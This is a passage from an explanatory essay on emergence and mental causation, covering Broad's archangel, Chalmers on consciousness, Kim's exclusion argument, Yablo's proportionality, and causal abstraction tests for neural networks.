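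Hofstadter also rejected the choice between holism and reductionism. In "Ant Fugue", the Crab shows his friends a picture in which the letters of "holism" are made of tiny copies of "reductionism", and those of "reductionism" are made of tiny copies of "holism". The largest letters spell "MU", a Zen master's answer to a monk who asked whether a dog has Buddha-nature. Hofstadter takes it to mean that the question should be withdrawn. The friends are listening to a fugue, in which several voices play versions of the same tune. They can follow one voice or hear the whole, but have trouble doing both at once, and neither is the correct way to listen.

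That is sensible advice for studying an ant colony. Fodor and Kim, however, disagreed about whether what we learn about pain in people also holds for octopuses, and the advice doesn't help there because that question has a yes-or-no answer.

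## Could a whole have powers that its parts do not fix?

Fodor and Kim disagreed about how to classify pain, but neither argued that it needs basic laws of its own. Defenders of strong emergence argue that brains, and sometimes even molecules, do need such laws. When John Stuart Mill first made a similar claim, it was much more modest, because he mainly wanted to explain why chemistry was harder to deduce than mechanics.

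### Effects that don't add up

If one force would move a ball three metres north and another would move it four metres east, together they move it five metres, to the same place it would reach if they acted one after the other. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill called this the normal way for causes to combine. Even when two causes cancel out, as when a drain empties a reservoir as fast as a stream fills it, each has its full effect.

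Chemical causes seemed to combine differently. Water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead isn't the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. Mill called the laws of such combinations *heteropathic* and thought living things had heteropathic laws too. But he noted that a compound weighs exactly as much as its elements, and he hoped chemists would find general rules for predicting what a new combination would produce.

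Whether a whole differs from the sum of its parts is a weak test for emergence. In the model of Pharaoh's ants, the trail of a colony of 1,500 differs from the combined trails of 15 colonies of 100, but a single equation predicts the trails at both colony sizes.

In *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), Lewes called an effect "emergent" if we can't trace it back to the separate contributions of its causes. He thought someone might eventually find a formula for how oxygen and hydrogen become water, but "till then we must regard the water as an emergent." By this definition, water would stop being emergent once we found the formula, even though the water itself would be the same.

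### Broad's archangel

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad wanted a distinction that didn't depend on how much anyone knew. He pointed out that to predict what a whole will do, we need to know how each part behaves separately and how those behaviours combine. The rule for combining them never follows from the separate behaviours alone. For example, a tap that delivers 10 litres a minute and another that delivers 5 may deliver less than 15 together if they share a pipe.

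Someone who has never seen a clock can predict what its springs and wheels will do, because we have learned the rule for clocks from other machines. Chemists in Broad's time had no such rule for silver chloride. Even after studying silver, chlorine and every other compound of either element, they would have had to examine a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties. Broad said that, as far as anyone knew, the law connecting those properties with the properties of its elements was "unique and ultimate."

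Broad called a law of this kind *trans-ordinal* because it links things of one order, such as compounds, to their components in the order below. An *intra-ordinal* law connects properties within one order. Broad sorted the properties of a living body in a similar way. Its mass is a property it shares with nonliving things, and an observer could probably deduce much about its heartbeat from chemistry and mechanics, but its power to reproduce might depend on a trans-ordinal law.

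The parts still determine the whole in one sense. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, the result has the properties of silver chloride, so those properties supervene on the elements and their arrangement. Broad's emergentist denies only that anyone could deduce the properties without having observed a sample of the compound.

Broad distinguished an impossible deduction from a difficult one by imagining a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanical, the archangel can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that each molecule has three hydrogen atoms, and that the gas dissolves easily in water. But even the archangel can't predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample if chemistry is emergent.

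But Broad thought that the archangel could not, in either case, predict what ammonia smells like. The archangel would know what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but would not know that a smell accompanies these changes unless someone had said so or the archangel had smelled ammonia.

Broad thought the law connecting nerves with smells had to be emergent. He was less sure about chemistry, where he allowed that apparent emergence might just reflect ignorance of microscopic structure or a lack of mathematical skill.

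According to *Brute Facts about Emergence* (Symons, 2018), anyone who believes in emergent properties has to accept brute facts, which have no explanation. Physicists also have basic laws they can't explain, so this isn't a decisive objection. But the number of such laws matters, and Broad's view allowed for an unexplained law about the compounds of each pair of elements, which for ninety elements means about 4,000 laws.

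### A seventh term for hydrogen

In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, McLaughlin (1992) says Broad's view would imply *configurational forces* in physics, which are fundamental forces that only certain arrangements of particles exert and that no pair of particles exerts. He thinks the idea is coherent, and that both Newtonian and quantum mechanics could accommodate such forces.

A hydrogen molecule shows what this would involve. Its two protons and two electrons form six pairs. In quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, an expression for a system's energy, determines how the system changes. For this molecule, it contains terms for the particles' motion and an electrical term for each pair (four attractions and two repulsions), along with some much smaller corrections. An emergentist could add another term that is zero unless the four particles form a molecule.

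In 1927, Walter Heitler and Fritz London showed that the six terms are enough to make two hydrogen atoms bind. Their calculation was rough, but later ones were far more accurate. In 1968, Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to pull the atoms apart, and their result differed from the best measurement by about one part in 10,000. Gerhard Herzberg repeated the measurement in 1970 with better equipment and found that the calculation had been right, so the gap was not a sign of a missing term.

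McLaughlin argues that successes of this kind, rather than the discovery of a logical mistake, ended the British emergentist tradition. In 1909, the chemist Walther Nernst still thought that chemical bonding probably required a force besides the electrical one. Broad gave the lectures behind his book in 1923, just before quantum mechanics arrived. Molecular biology then made special forces in living things look as unlikely as special forces in molecules. McLaughlin finds "not a scintilla of evidence" for configurational forces.

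### Do chemists put the shape in by hand?

The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry thinks this history makes reduction look more successful than it is. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, boils at 78 °C, while dimethyl ether boils at −24 °C. Yet a molecule of either consists of two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons, so both have the same full Hamiltonian, which does not specify which nuclei are next to each other.

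Using the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, chemists usually fix the nuclei in chosen positions and calculate what the electrons will do around them. Hendry objects that chemists are then assuming the molecule's structure when they should be deriving it. He concludes that physics hasn't ruled out strong emergence in chemistry, and that a molecule's structure may constrain how its parts behave.

One reply is that chemists don't need to assume a particular shape. They can repeat the calculation for many arrangements of the nuclei and see which have the lowest energy. The results form a landscape with one valley for ethanol and another for dimethyl ether, and the bond lengths and angles at the bottom of each valley agree well with measurements. Chemists do assume that the nuclei stay close to one arrangement instead of spreading over many. This assumption is reasonable because even the lightest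 nucleus is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, but it doesn't follow from the full Hamiltonian alone.

Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert have argued that this leftover problem is the measurement problem of quantum mechanics, the question of why we find things in definite places when the equations let them spread out. If so, it isn't specific to molecules. Hendry is right that a derivation is missing, but that doesn't show that a force is missing. To show that, we would need a molecule that behaves differently from what an accurate calculation predicts.

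### More powers or fewer

In *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), the philosopher Jessica Wilson compares the powers of a higher-level feature with those of its base, the lower-level state it depends on. Suppose the base has powers a, b and c.

| Powers of the higher-level feature | Wilson's verdict |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | It is nothing over and above its base |
| a and b | It is weakly emergent |
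| a, b and a new power, d | It is strongly emergent |

It may seem odd that having fewer powers could make something distinct. But suppose a woman wants tea, and the state of her neurons has the power to send her to the kitchen and also the power to produce a certain pattern on a brain scan. Her brother's want for tea sends him to the kitchen too, but produces a different pattern. The want can then have the power that the two cases share without having the power to produce either pattern. It is distinct from the neural state, yet it can't do anything that the neural state can't. (Wilson's "weak emergence" is therefore about powers, while Bedau's is about whether we have to run a simulation.)

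It is hard to say when a power is new. Broad noted that we can describe silver chloride as obeying a new law, or we can say that silver and chlorine always had hidden powers that appear only in each other's presence. If we choose the second description, we can attribute any surprising power to the parts, and nothing will count as strongly emergent.

Wilson avoids this by counting a power as new if it depends on a fundamental interaction besides those that physicists recognise at the lower level. This criterion is close to McLaughlin's idea of a configurational force, and it means that experimenters could in principle test whether a whole has new powers.

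### What would count as evidence?

To show that a whole has powers its parts do not fix, an experimenter would have to predict how the parts should move, using laws established in simpler systems, and then find that they consistently move differently only when organised in a certain way. The experimenter would also have to rule out ordinary explanations for the difference, which has been the difficult part in the past.

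The nucleus of tritium, for example, has one proton and two neutrons. Pulling it apart takes about 8.5 million electronvolts, but one widely used model of the forces between pairs gives only about 7.6 million. Physicists therefore add a force that acts only when three particles are close together. This looks like a configurational force, but physicists don't regard it as fundamental. Protons and neutrons have parts, so each one can change internally when others are near. A model that treats them as simple particles leaves this out. The apparent emergence came from ignoring a lower level, as Broad had warned it might.

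Quantum measurement may be a more promising place to look for such powers. On some interpretations, the ordinary quantum equation stops applying during a measurement, and Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, suggests that this would amount to a law about high-level configurations. Physicists can look for such a breakdown by testing whether large objects still show interference, as waves do. In 2025, Sebastian Pedalino and colleagues reported interference in sodium particles that can each contain more than 7,000 atoms, so the equation still held at that size. If interference did fail for larger objects, that alone wouldn't establish strong emergence. In some theories, every particle has a tiny chance of collapsing on its own, so the effect in a large object would follow from its parts.

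Nobody can do a similar test on a brain, because a neuron is far too complicated for anyone to calculate its behaviour accurately from electrons and nuclei. The case against special forces in brains is therefore indirect. The known forces account for smaller systems, and biologists haven't needed any others to explain how neurons work. That is good evidence, though weaker than the evidence about hydrogen.

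### Consciousness

These tests are about how things move, but the archangel's trouble was with predicting the smell of ammonia. Chalmers likewise distinguishes emergent behaviour from emergent qualities. He doesn't know whether any behaviour is strongly emergent. But he thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, and he says so again in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006).

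He supports this with two well-known thought experiments. One is about a colour-blind scientist who knows every physical fact about brains but can't work out what it is like to see red. This is very close to Broad's example of the archangel. The other is about a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. We can set out the argument from that world in steps:

1. We can describe such a world without contradicting ourselves.
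2. If so, the physical facts leave it open whether anyone is conscious.
3. In that case, nobody could deduce that people are conscious from the physical facts alone.
4. But people are conscious, and their experiences vary with the states of their brains. So there must be further basic laws that connect the two.

Chalmers compares these further laws to Broad's trans-ordinal laws. He expects that an exact physical copy of someone in our world would also be conscious, but because of the further laws and not physics alone.

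Physicalists, who think the physical facts settle all the others, disagree about where the argument fails. Dennett rejects step 1. He thinks people only think they can imagine a world without consciousness, because they don't imagine the physical facts in nearly enough detail. Similarly, someone with only a vague idea of molecules might claim to imagine boiling water whose molecules hardly move.

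Others accept step 1 but reject step 2. We can have two ideas of one thing without realising it, as people did with water and H₂O. Someone who knows no chemistry can describe a world with H₂O but no water, yet no such world is possible. Perhaps pain is likewise a brain state, and we think about it in two unconnected ways. Chalmers replies that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that H₂O is what fills the lakes and comes out of taps, and so that it is water. It is hard to see how she could work out in the same way that a brain state hurts.

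David Lewis gave a different reply to the example of the scientist. He argued that if she gained colour vision, she would become able to recognise and imagine red, but she wouldn't learn a new fact. Learning to ride a bicycle also involves more than learning facts about bicycles, and that doesn't mean cycling is beyond physics.

Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 37 per cent thought a physical duplicate without consciousness was conceivable but not possible, 24 per cent thought it was possible, and 16 per cent thought it was inconceivable.

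The imagined world also creates a difficulty for Chalmers. In it, his unconscious double writes the same papers about consciousness, for the same physical reasons. So it seems that we can explain why the real Chalmers wrote his papers without mentioning his consciousness. This doesn't refute him, but it gives us less reason to trust the feeling that physics leaves something out. No measurement of behaviour or brain activity could decide the matter, since the two worlds would give the same readings.

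### Would the double want a drink?

Wants in the functional sense don't raise the same problem. Suppose a thirsty woman has an unconscious double. A dry mouth switches on a state in the double that sends her to the kitchen, or to a neighbour's house if the kitchen tap is broken. The state switches off once she has drunk some water. Wanting water in the functional sense requires nothing more, so we would contradict ourselves by saying that the double had such a state but didn't want water in that sense.

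Broad's archangel could therefore discover the want by calculating what the woman would do if the tap were broken, or the glass were out of sight, or someone had already given her water. The calculation might be very long, but the archangel would not need an additional law linking neurons to wants. We did the same on a small scale when we worked out the "drink" unit's behaviour from a few connection strengths.

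Chalmers largely agrees. He argues that someone who knew all the physical facts, and all the facts about consciousness, could in principle deduce everything else. He also counts neural networks and Hofstadter's 35 users as cases where the higher-level behaviour follows from the lower level. Stephan's *Phenomenal emergence* similarly distinguishes the kind of emergence that might apply to conscious experience from the kind that might apply to networks and robots.

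The archangel may need to look beyond the woman's head. Whether she wants *her grandmother's* cup, for instance, depends partly on who owned the cup, just as whether a painting is an El Greco depends on who painted it. But those are also facts about how physical things were arranged in the past. If someone insists that a real want has to be felt, the question is again about consciousness, and Chalmers's argument applies.

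### "It emerges"

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that people use "emergence" as if it were an explanation. If someone asks why the stock market crashed, answering "It's an emergent phenomenon" is about as helpful as answering "It's not a quark." He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether we expect anything different. In his view, "Intelligence is emergent" fails this test because it gives no new predictions about any mind.

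He doesn't object to saying that one thing emerges *from* another if a specific model follows. The equation for the ants' trail is such a model, and we could delete "emerge" from a description of it without losing anything.

The objection therefore shows that calling something emergent doesn't explain how it works, but the word can still indicate what kind of explanation to look for. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling consciousness emergent conveys more than calling it a phenomenon. The operating system that slows down at 35 users is a clearer example. Calling that limit emergent doesn't explain it, but does imply that the number isn't stored anywhere, so a programmer needn't search for it.

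A comment on *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 post, also complains that Yudkowsky attacked confused versions of the idea and ignored its best defenders. This is fair in Broad's case. If silver chloride were emergent in his sense, nobody could ever calculate its properties from the laws that govern simpler systems. That claim explained none of the compound's properties, but it was definite, and chemists had a way to find out that it was wrong.

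## Do wants cause anything, or only the particles?

If only ordinary physical forces act in a brain, the particles seem to cause everything that happens there, and it isn't clear what is left for a want to cause. Hofstadter approaches this problem in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) by imagining a computer made of dominoes.

A spring stands each domino up again soon after it falls. The rows branch, join and form loops, so they can carry signals as wires do. The network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in a stretch reserved for the input, then tips over the network's first domino. One loop checks whether the number is divisible by 2, another checks whether it is divisible by 3, and so on. If any loop finds a divisor, a signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch.

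Suppose a visitor who doesn't know what the network is for points at a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. We could answer that the domino before it never falls, or that 641 is prime. Both answers are true, but the first leaves us to explain why the previous domino never falls. From the second, we can also predict that the row would stay up for 643, which is prime, and fall for 640.

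Hofstadter concludes that the primality of 641 plays a causal role because the best explanation of what the dominoes do depends on it. This requires no force beyond the laws that govern each domino, he adds, but the arrangement of the dominoes determines what happens. He also asks whether the marbles in the careenium push the clusters around or the clusters push the marbles. He answers that it depends on which level we look at, and he says the same of brains.

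The reviewer in Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* finds the domino argument inescapable and calls it "arbitrary and fallacious" to treat particle explanations as more fundamental. The reviewer complains that Hofstadter later disowns the argument by saying that consciousness can't push matter around because physical law alone determines what matter does. The reviewer replies that physical laws can't push anything either, since they are only predictions and explanations. Maden (2025), in *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?*, thinks Hofstadter's book defends the causal power of thoughts. Both readings have some support, since the domino chapter denies that patterns add a force but still calls them causes.

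Hofstadter calls primality a cause because it is useful for explaining what the dominoes do, but usefulness isn't enough. A falling barometer is a useful guide to a coming storm but doesn't cause it. We also can't make 641 divisible by 2 to see what the dominoes would do. We can only change the number of dominoes in the input stretch, so it's more accurate to say that the divisor stretch stays up because the number of dominoes in the input is prime. This holds only while the network works. If someone has glued a domino in the divisor stretch to the floor, that domino will stay up for 640 too.

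### Kim's exclusion argument

Many philosophers think that everything is physical but that wants are not identical to states of neurons, since different neural states could realise the same want, such as wanting tea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls Kim's exclusion argument the leading objection to this view.

1. *Dependence without identity.* Her want depends on the state of her neurons but isn't the same thing as that state.
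2. *Closure.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So some state of her neurons is enough to make her legs move.
3. *Exclusion.* Effects don't generally have two separate causes, each of them enough. So if the neural state is enough, nothing distinct from it is a cause as well.
4. Therefore her want has no causal work left to do.

An effect can have two sufficient causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. But it would be a strange coincidence if this happened every time someone acted. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's 1991 remark that such double causing "seems absurd".

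In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo uses a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine* to show why the third premise is tempting. Early one morning, a boy named Douglas points at his town and orders it to wake up, and the courthouse clock booms. We don't believe he made the clock boom, because its cogwheel and clapper were enough to make it boom. But his nerves and muscles were also enough to move his finger, so by the same reasoning his decision to point didn't move it.

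Kim took it for granted that mental states such as wants cause things, and so he rejected the first premise, as *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains. The table shows the main options.

| Reply | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| The want is a physical state, so there is only one cause (Kim) | 1 |
| Some movements have no sufficient physical cause (strong emergence) | 2 |
| The want and the neural state are both causes, and this is no coincidence | 3 |
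| The want is a cause and the exact neural state is not | 3 |
| Wants cause nothing | None |

*Experiments on Causal Exclusion* uses the name "conciliationists" for people who give the third reply. They can point out that the two stones are independent, so either could have missed while the other hit. The woman's want and her neural state are not independent, because without that state she would not have the want unless another state realised it. The want and the neural state are more like a crowd and the people in it, which can both block a street without any coincidence.

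Kim himself didn't believe that only particles cause things. He denied that his argument shows neurons cause nothing, even though neurons depend on atoms. He also accepted that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its molecules can, such as break someone's toe. His argument compares two properties of the same thing, such as a person's want and the state of her brain. He thought it doesn't rule out the table's mass as a cause, because that mass is nothing more than the combined mass of the table's parts.

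### Red or scarlet?

In 1992 Yablo described a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Its being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so by Kim's third premise its being red did nothing. That seems wrong, because she would also have pecked at a crimson target. *Proportionality* (2021) calls "scarlet" overly specific, and Yablo says that red is more *proportional* to the effect.

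By his test, one possible cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. Likewise, the woman's want screens off the pattern of firing if she would still have gone to the kitchen with the same want and a slightly different pattern.

Yablo also explains why mental and physical causes aren't rivals. If Socrates guzzled the hemlock, then drinking it was part of guzzling it, though not in the way a hand is part of a body. Similarly, being red is part of being scarlet, and Yablo suggests that mental states are part of their physical states in this sense. A whole can cause something without preventing its parts from causing it too, so a physical cause needn't rule out a mental one.

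*Crimson brain, red mind* objects that the comparison with colours fails. For example, a spot can't be both scarlet and crimson, but the physical states that can realise a mental state don't have to exclude each other. That is a problem for Yablo's account of how wants relate to neurons, though the screening-off test could still be sound.

The coarser cause isn't always the more proportional one. If the trainers had rewarded Sophie only for pecking at crimson targets, crimson would match the effect better than red.

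It would also be a mistake to demand a perfect match, because so strict a rule would usually leave an effect with no cause at all. A cause would have to screen off every other candidate, and none of them could screen it off. Yablo makes a rough calculation in which each of these two conditions has an even chance of holding in any one comparison, so a candidate survives a comparison with probability 1/4. With five candidates, each has a 1/256 chance of surviving all four of its comparisons. The chance that all five fail is (255/256)⁵, or about 98 per cent.

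### What happens if we change the want?

On James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the needle isn't a cause of storms. Replacing 641 dominoes with 640 makes the divisor stretch fall, so by this test, having a prime number of dominoes is a cause of that stretch staying up.

When experimenters test one possible cause, they usually hold the others fixed. But nobody can change the woman's want while holding all of her neurons fixed, because the want supervenes on physical facts that include the state of her neurons. Woodward argues that we shouldn't require such a test. It would be like asking whether the temperature of a gas affects its pressure when every molecule keeps the same velocity.

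A higher-level variable can still fail the test if its effects depend on how it is produced. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines's example is total cholesterol, which includes a kind associated with more heart disease and a kind associated with less. The instruction "raise total cholesterol" is ambiguous because the result may depend on which kind goes up. In the row of ten coins, the longest run of heads has the same fault, but the number of heads doesn't. A want is a good causal variable only if different ways of producing it lead to much the same behaviour.

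Woodward's example of an intention comes from research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* reports that a computer program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

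The program used average firing rates, and many sequences of firing have the same average rate. A neuron that fires in five of 100 one-millisecond slots can do so in about 75 million ways. If only the rate matters, changing one sequence to another with the same rate won't change where the monkey reaches. But Andersen's team recorded the neurons without rearranging their firing, so their results are only indirect evidence about what would happen if someone did.

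### When the want excludes the neurons

List and Menzies turn the idea of a well-matched cause into two conditions. The presence of F makes a difference to G if, among relevantly similar situations, G is present in all those with F and absent in all those without F. In their example, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and patients recover if they take 150 or more. One patient takes 150 and recovers.

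| Proposed cause | Does everyone with it recover? | Does everyone without it stay ill? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 mg | No, 100 mg isn't enough | Yes |
| At least 150 mg | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly 150 mg | Yes | No, 200 mg also works |

Only "at least 150 mg" meets both conditions. The same test applies to a monkey that intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so. The intention meets both conditions if the monkey reaches whenever it has that intention and not otherwise. The exact firing pattern fails the second condition, because the monkey would also have reached with a different pattern that realised the same intention. So the intention is the cause and excludes the pattern as a cause, which List and Menzies call *downwards exclusion*.

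Some effects don't depend on how the lower level realises their cause. Hofstadter gives a good example. When he was eight, his mother put on a record of a Chopin étude and he fell in love with it. If she had lowered the needle a millisecond later, every air molecule in the room would have moved differently, but he would have heard the same music.

In other cases the lower level excludes the higher one. If Sophie pecks only at crimson, for example, redness fails the first condition. Sometimes both levels meet the conditions. List and Menzies therefore think the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, so we can't establish it by reasoning alone.

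The verdict depends on which situations we count as relevantly similar. Suppose the trainers have only two cards, one scarlet and one blue. If the card hadn't been scarlet, it would have been blue, and Sophie wouldn't have pecked, so scarlet and red both pass the test.

A more serious worry is that ruling out an exact firing pattern as the cause doesn't rule out everything physical. The average firing rate is also a fact about neurons, and it may match the monkey's reach as well as the intention does. Kim could say that the intention *is* the firing rate, which would be a reduction. Yablo can reply with W. V. Quine's example of a cat that wants to get onto a roof. The physiological states that would count as this want are too varied for any manageable anatomical description to cover. Kim may be right about some wants and Yablo about others. A monkey's plan to reach to the left seems much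 more likely to have a simple neural description than a person's wish to become a doctor.

A well-matched higher-level cause doesn't have to be the only cause. A complete table of microstates would also specify what the monkey would do in each case, and it would include every difference that matters. Woodward accepts that proportionality permits coarse descriptions but doesn't require them. This seems enough to defend the claim that wants are causes, as long as we don't also insist that neurons cause nothing.

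### Does a cause have to produce its effect?

Kim replied that all this shows only that wants are relevant to *explaining* behaviour. If a gardener goes on holiday and forgets to arrange for watering, her plants die. Her forgetting makes a difference, because the plants would have lived if she had remembered. But nothing passes from her to the plants, and the loss of water from their cells *produces* their death. Kim thought that human agency needs causes that produce their effects, and that neurons already produce all of our behaviour.

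This distinction is reasonable, but it creates a problem for neurons too. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer points out that many ordinary causes work by removing an obstacle. A nerve makes a muscle contract by triggering the release of calcium, which moves a blocking protein out of the way. The muscle then uses energy it had already stored. If producing an effect means supplying the energy for it, the nerve doesn't produce the contraction. Kim could count any unbroken physical process from cause to effect as production, but then he would have to explain why a process we describe as a want doesn't qualify.

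Loewer has also argued that production isn't part of fundamental physics. The basic laws relate the whole state of a region at one time to its state at another, without singling out one particle as producing what another does. This supports the Physics World reviewer's remark that laws don't push anything. Production might still be real in higher-level processes, but then Kim can't assume that it happens only at the fundamental level.

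### The wheel and its atoms

Some people think wants act through *downward causation*, in which a whole affects its own parts. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry defended this idea. In an essay that Hofstadter quotes, Sperry claimed that "the causal potency of an idea" becomes just as real as that of a molecule. In 1969 he compared the brain to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its atoms along regardless of what each would have done on its own.

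If a wheel rolls at two metres per second, an atom on its rim is at rest for an instant when it touches the ground and moves at four metres per second at the top. We could hardly understand this looping path without mentioning the wheel. The wheel's shape makes a difference to the atom's path, because the atom would move differently if someone cut the wheel square.

But the atom's neighbours and gravity account for all the force on it, so the wheel adds no further force. The wheel's shape now can affect where an atom is a second later, but the wheel's motion can't cause its atoms' motion at the same moment, because the wheel's motion consists of theirs. Sperry's example therefore supports the claim that organisation matters, which few reductionists would deny. If he meant more than that, he was defending strong emergence, and the wheel is no evidence for it.

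In *Downward Causation*, the physicist Sean Carroll says the idea seems "completely wrong-headed" to him, though he stresses that the subject is outside his field. He treats the exclusion argument as a point about closed sets of equations. For example, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 have just one solution, x = 6 and y = 4. Any third equation in x and y either follows from these two, as xy = 24 does, or contradicts them, as xy = 25 does. Similarly, if the equations for atoms are complete, any equation for how wants affect atoms is either redundant or inconsistent with them.

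Carroll argues that if we can predict what people do from their reasons without mentioning atoms, then reasons are as real as atoms. He quotes Fodor's remark that if wanting doesn't literally cause reaching, "it's the end of the world", and assures us that it isn't the end of the world. He pictures the levels side by side, with a map showing which states in one vocabulary correspond to which in the other. He thinks problems arise when we mix vocabularies, and that asking what effect a person's feelings have on their protons produces "syntax errors".

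Carroll's ban on mixing levels seems too strict. One of his readers asked whether we may still say "I turned the car key", and another pointed out that a severed nerve can explain why someone's hand didn't move when they chose to move it. Doctors mix levels all the time. "Fear raises the level of adrenaline in the blood" combines a mental word with a chemical one, and researchers can test it by frightening volunteers and taking blood samples. Carroll replied to some of these comments that when a vocabulary isn't enough to predict events, we should add to it until it is. That is sensible, but the resulting vocabulary may contain both fear and adrenaline. It would be a mistake to treat the fear as one more thing that pushes on the molecules alongside the neurons.

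### Agreeing on every experiment

Suppose scientists could change the thirsty woman's brain in any way they chose. If they removed her want, she would stay in her chair. If they changed the firing pattern but kept the want, she would still make tea, though her hand would take a slightly different path to the cup. The want would then be the better-matched cause of her making tea, while the firing pattern would be the better-matched cause of the exact path her hand took.

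Kim could accept all of this and still say that the want is just her neural state under another name, while Yablo could say that they are two different properties. No further intervention would show which philosopher is right, because both would predict the same results. They could also still disagree about whether a cause has to produce its effect. Part of that disagreement is about words, and using two different words for "cause" would remove it. The rest is about whether being responsible for what we do requires production, which an intervention can't settle.

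A further disagreement is about felt desire. We have treated the woman's want as a state that steers her behaviour, so removing it obviously changes what she does. It is much less clear how anyone could test whether the unpleasant *feeling* of thirst affects her behaviour. A drug that removed the feeling would also change her neurons, and those changes alone might explain why she stopped looking for a drink. If Chalmers is right that she could have an unconscious double, the feeling may have no effect on her behaviour. Kim also worried about this. He thought we could reduce wants and beliefs to physical states that play the right role, but not the way experiences feel.

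## How can one test whether a higher-level description is right?

Before experimenters can change whether a woman wants tea, they have to decide which of her brain states count as wanting it. If they could choose those states however they liked, even after seeing the results, they could make almost any claim about her wants come out true.

The same problem arises for computers. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple type, and John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Both thought these conclusions followed from the popular view that an object runs a program if we can match its states with the program's, but neither wanted to defend the conclusions themselves.

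Suppose a traffic-light program goes from red to green to amber and back to red, and a rock in the sun warms from 20.1 °C to 20.2, 20.3 and then 20.4. If 20.1 and 20.4 count as red, 20.2 as green and 20.3 as amber, the rock has run the program. We could match the rock to any other program in the same way, because we can choose what each temperature counts as after the rock has warmed.

David Chalmers replied that the matches must also hold for states that did not occur. If a cloud had covered the sun, the rock might have cooled from 20.2 back to 20.1, and the "lights" would have gone from green straight to red. Real traffic lights would have shown amber after green, with or without the cloud.

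Chalmers noticed that this requirement is still too weak. If the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial, we can match each position of the dial with a different history of the program, including histories that never happened. He therefore required the parts to match too. If a program stores three numbers, each must correspond to its own part of the object, and those parts must affect each other as the numbers do. A wall has many molecules, but nobody has found parts of it that affect each other as WordStar's variables do.

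### Intervene, then translate

*Causal abstraction* turns Chalmers's reply into a test. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published an influential definition in 2019, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the idea to explain what it means for a brain or a neural network to carry out an algorithm. The test needs a detailed model L, a simpler model H, a map τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω that translates interventions. The condition is

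τ(result of L under intervention i) = result of H under intervention ω(i).

We can intervene on the detailed system, let it run, and translate the result into the terms of the simple model. Or we can translate the intervention into those terms first and run the simple model. If the simple model is right, both ways give the same answer. This test is stricter than closure, which only requires good predictions of what the system does when left alone. The number of heads in a row of coins, for example, meets that weaker requirement.

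For example, suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs x + y + z. Someone suggests that it first works out x + y, and that a particular part of the network holds the result. We can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the state of that part. On the hypothesis, it stands for 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the part's state with the recorded one.
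3. The simple model says the output should now be 9 + 3 = 12, instead of 6.

If the output is 12, the hypothesis has passed one test, but other hypotheses pass it too.

| What the part really holds | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 33 |
| x + z | 12 | 52 |
| y + z | 12 | 61 |
| x alone | 9 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

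Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the matching number in (1, 2, 3), so the first test can't show which two numbers the part has added, but the second can. Researchers therefore run many such swaps and report the percentage that give the predicted output.

We can test for a want in the same way. In the toy network described earlier, "drink" and "hold" are supposed to keep a goal active. If we copy their states from a thirsty run into one where the mouth isn't dry and a glass is in sight, the network should reach for the glass, and it does.

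An advantage of swaps is that they use only states the system can actually reach. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. One unit holds x − y and another holds y − x, with negative values replaced by 0. Both units are 0 if the inputs are the same, and one of them is 1 if the inputs differ, so we might translate "the units are equal" as "the inputs are the same". But if someone forced both units to 1, which no input can do, we would translate this state as "the inputs are the same", while a later unit that adds the two would respond as if the inputs differed. Geiger and colleagues give a network with units of this kind, and their strictest notion of abstraction covers only states that some input could produce.

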